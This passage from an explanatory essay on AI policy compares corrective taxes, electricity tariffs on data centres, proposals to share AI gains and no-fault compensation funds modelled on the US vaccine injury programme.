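Faivre and Cen conclude that a tax corrects behaviour better the more directly it targets the harmful activity, while a tax on profits is better for sharing the gains or paying for regulators. An electricity tax would be a much better remedy for a strained power grid than for loneliness, since an AI companion that chats with teenagers all day may use much less power than a system that designs medicines.

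The company that owes the tax may also pass it on to customers. That is acceptable if the aim is to reduce use, but less so if the aim is to make shareholders share their gains. Companies can move their computing to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen think some harms, including discrimination and loss of privacy, should not be taxed, because a price would imply that companies may violate people's rights if they pay enough.

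Taxes on AI have one political advantage in the United States because Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority, while most other bills need a larger majority in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Governments also already know how to collect and audit taxes.

### A tax on dependence

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what might happen if people rely on AI instead of thinking for themselves. In the model, each person has some unaided ability to reason and a "cognitive debt", the work they produced with AI but could not reproduce or check. The ratio Ω is society's total debt divided by its total unaided ability. As Ω rises in the model, a crisis becomes more likely and more damaging, because many people depend on the same AI systems and fewer can catch those systems' mistakes.

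Each person bears only part of this risk. Heavy AI use also raises the standard of output that employers expect, which pressures everyone else to use AI. People therefore rely on AI more than is good for society. Meng derives a corrective tax on AI use that depends on Ω.

This account clearly explains how a diffuse harm could justify a tax, but no government could collect such a tax soon. The people in the model cannot observe Ω, and a real tax office would not know it either. The model also treats AI that does someone's work differently from AI that tutors them or checks their reasoning, but a tax on the amount of text a chatbot produces would charge a student who asks for an explanation as much as one who asks for a finished essay. The tax is also based on a theoretical claim that dependence makes crises worse, which researchers would need to test before anyone could set a rate.

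### Proposals to share the gains

Most current American proposals are better at sharing wealth than at correcting harm. Faivre and Cen describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would tax large AI companies once, in shares, to start a public investment fund. Senator Mark Kelly has proposed an "AI Horizon Fund" that would use contributions from technology firms to support workers, infrastructure and environmental repairs. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes into account data centres' energy use. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a fund that would distribute some of the gains from owning AI companies.

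A one-time tax paid in shares raises revenue but hardly deters harm, since a company would owe the same amount however many people its next product put out of work. It could compensate people if the law directed the money to those who had lost the most. The public would also share in future profits without anyone having to forecast them. But the public would own part of the companies its government regulates, and strict rules could reduce the value of its shares.

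Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers is not an externality in itself, which fits the earlier point about losses that come through wages. They worry about the wider effects. AI can reduce demand for the same skill in several industries at once, so displaced workers may have nowhere to use it. Governments also lose tax revenue, because employers pay payroll tax on a clerk's wages but not on a chatbot.

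Those taxes often pay for the public programmes that displaced workers need. A modest tax on AI services could replace some of the money and reduce the tax advantage of using software instead of people. It would also raise the price of AI that helps clerks do their jobs better, because a tax office would have trouble distinguishing it from AI that replaces them.

### Who pays for the power?

Electricity is much easier to measure, because utilities already record how much each data centre uses. Faivre and Cen report that AEP Ohio, a power company, told residential customers to expect their bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Part of such an increase may come from a higher market price, which benefits whoever sells the power. The rest may pay for new power lines and other equipment that the utility would not otherwise have needed.

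Households can face higher bills even if a data centre uses less power than expected. A utility has to build for the demand it predicts. If the demand doesn't appear, regulators may let the utility recover the cost from all its customers.

Ohio's utility regulator has responded with a tariff that requires large data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 therefore pays for 85 megawatts. The rule is binding, and it discourages companies from reserving power they may never need. It does not compensate households for past price increases, and it cannot stop prices from rising if data centres use all the power they reserved.

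Some AI companies have also made voluntary promises. In early 2026, Microsoft and Anthropic each said they would cover electricity costs that their data centres would otherwise pass on to other customers. Such a promise can protect households if the company keeps it, but it is much weaker than a tariff. Residents who think a data centre has raised their bills would struggle to enforce it unless its terms were also in a contract with the utility or required by a regulator. It is also hard to tell how much of a price rise one data centre caused, so the company might decide for itself how much it owed.

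Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first US tax directly on data centres' electricity use. Such a tax gives companies a reason to use less power, but it compensates the people harmed only if the revenue reaches them. Faivre and Cen warn that this does not happen automatically.

### Compensation without a lawsuit

A fund can pay victims without deciding which company was at fault. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) considers vaccine injury programmes as one model for AI. Congress created the main American programme in 1986. Injured people claim against the government in a special court process, without having to prove that a manufacturer was careless or that a vaccine was defective. In return, they generally have to use the programme before they can sue the manufacturer.

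The table compares it with two hypothetical funds for AI:

| | US vaccine programme | Fund for users of AI companions | Fund for displaced workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Manufacturers, through a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents | Providers, through a charge per hour of use | Providers, or firms that buy AI services |
| Who claims | People whom a covered vaccine may have injured | Users with a medical diagnosis | People who lose jobs in listed occupations |
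| What they must prove | A listed injury within a set time, or that the vaccine caused another injury | Heavy use before the diagnosis | What job they lost and when |

The programme relies mainly on a list of injuries. If someone develops a listed condition soon enough after a vaccination, the programme presumes the vaccine caused it unless the government can show another cause. The programme may therefore pay some people whom a vaccine did not hurt, but it spares others a scientific dispute they could not afford.

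The same presumption would be more expensive for AI companions, because loneliness and depression are common among people who never use them. In the earlier example, a companion app raised the rate of severe loneliness among its users from 20% to 30%. If a million people used it, 300,000 would be severely lonely, but the app would have caused only 100,000 of those cases. Suppose the loss in each case was $300. Paying all 300,000 people that amount would cost $90 million, three times the harm the app had done. The fund could instead pay each person $100, which would keep the total at $30 million, but the people the app had harmed would recover only a third of their loss.

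A vaccine fund of this kind compensates much more than it deters. The tax is the same for a very safe vaccine as for a slightly less safe one against the same disease, so it gives manufacturers no reason to make their vaccines safer. An AI fund could charge each provider according to the measured effect of its product, which would deter harm as well. But measuring those effects would require the same experiments as a well-designed corrective tax.

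Tran asks why the public should underwrite private risks from a technology that, unlike vaccination, does not clearly provide a public good. Vaccines can protect people who never receive them, which gives the government a reason to shield manufacturers from some lawsuits. A companion app has no comparable claim to legal protection. If its provider offered to pay into a fund in exchange for immunity, a legislature would have good reason to still allow lawsuits over harms that people can trace to the app.

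Like public unemployment insurance, the fund could help anyone who lost a job in a listed occupation, without requiring proof that AI was the cause. The reason to charge AI companies would then be that they benefit from AI, since no one could claim that they had caused every loss.

The Manila clerk would still have trouble collecting, because the American proposals are meant mainly for Americans. Many governments outside the United States already tax digital services by making the seller collect the money, so the Philippines could tax AI services sold there and spend the proceeds on its own workers. But if an American bank closes its Manila call centre and runs the replacement software in Virginia, no sale takes place in the Philippines for the government to tax. An international fund could compensate the clerk, but Tran warns that countries competing over AI may be unwilling to create one.
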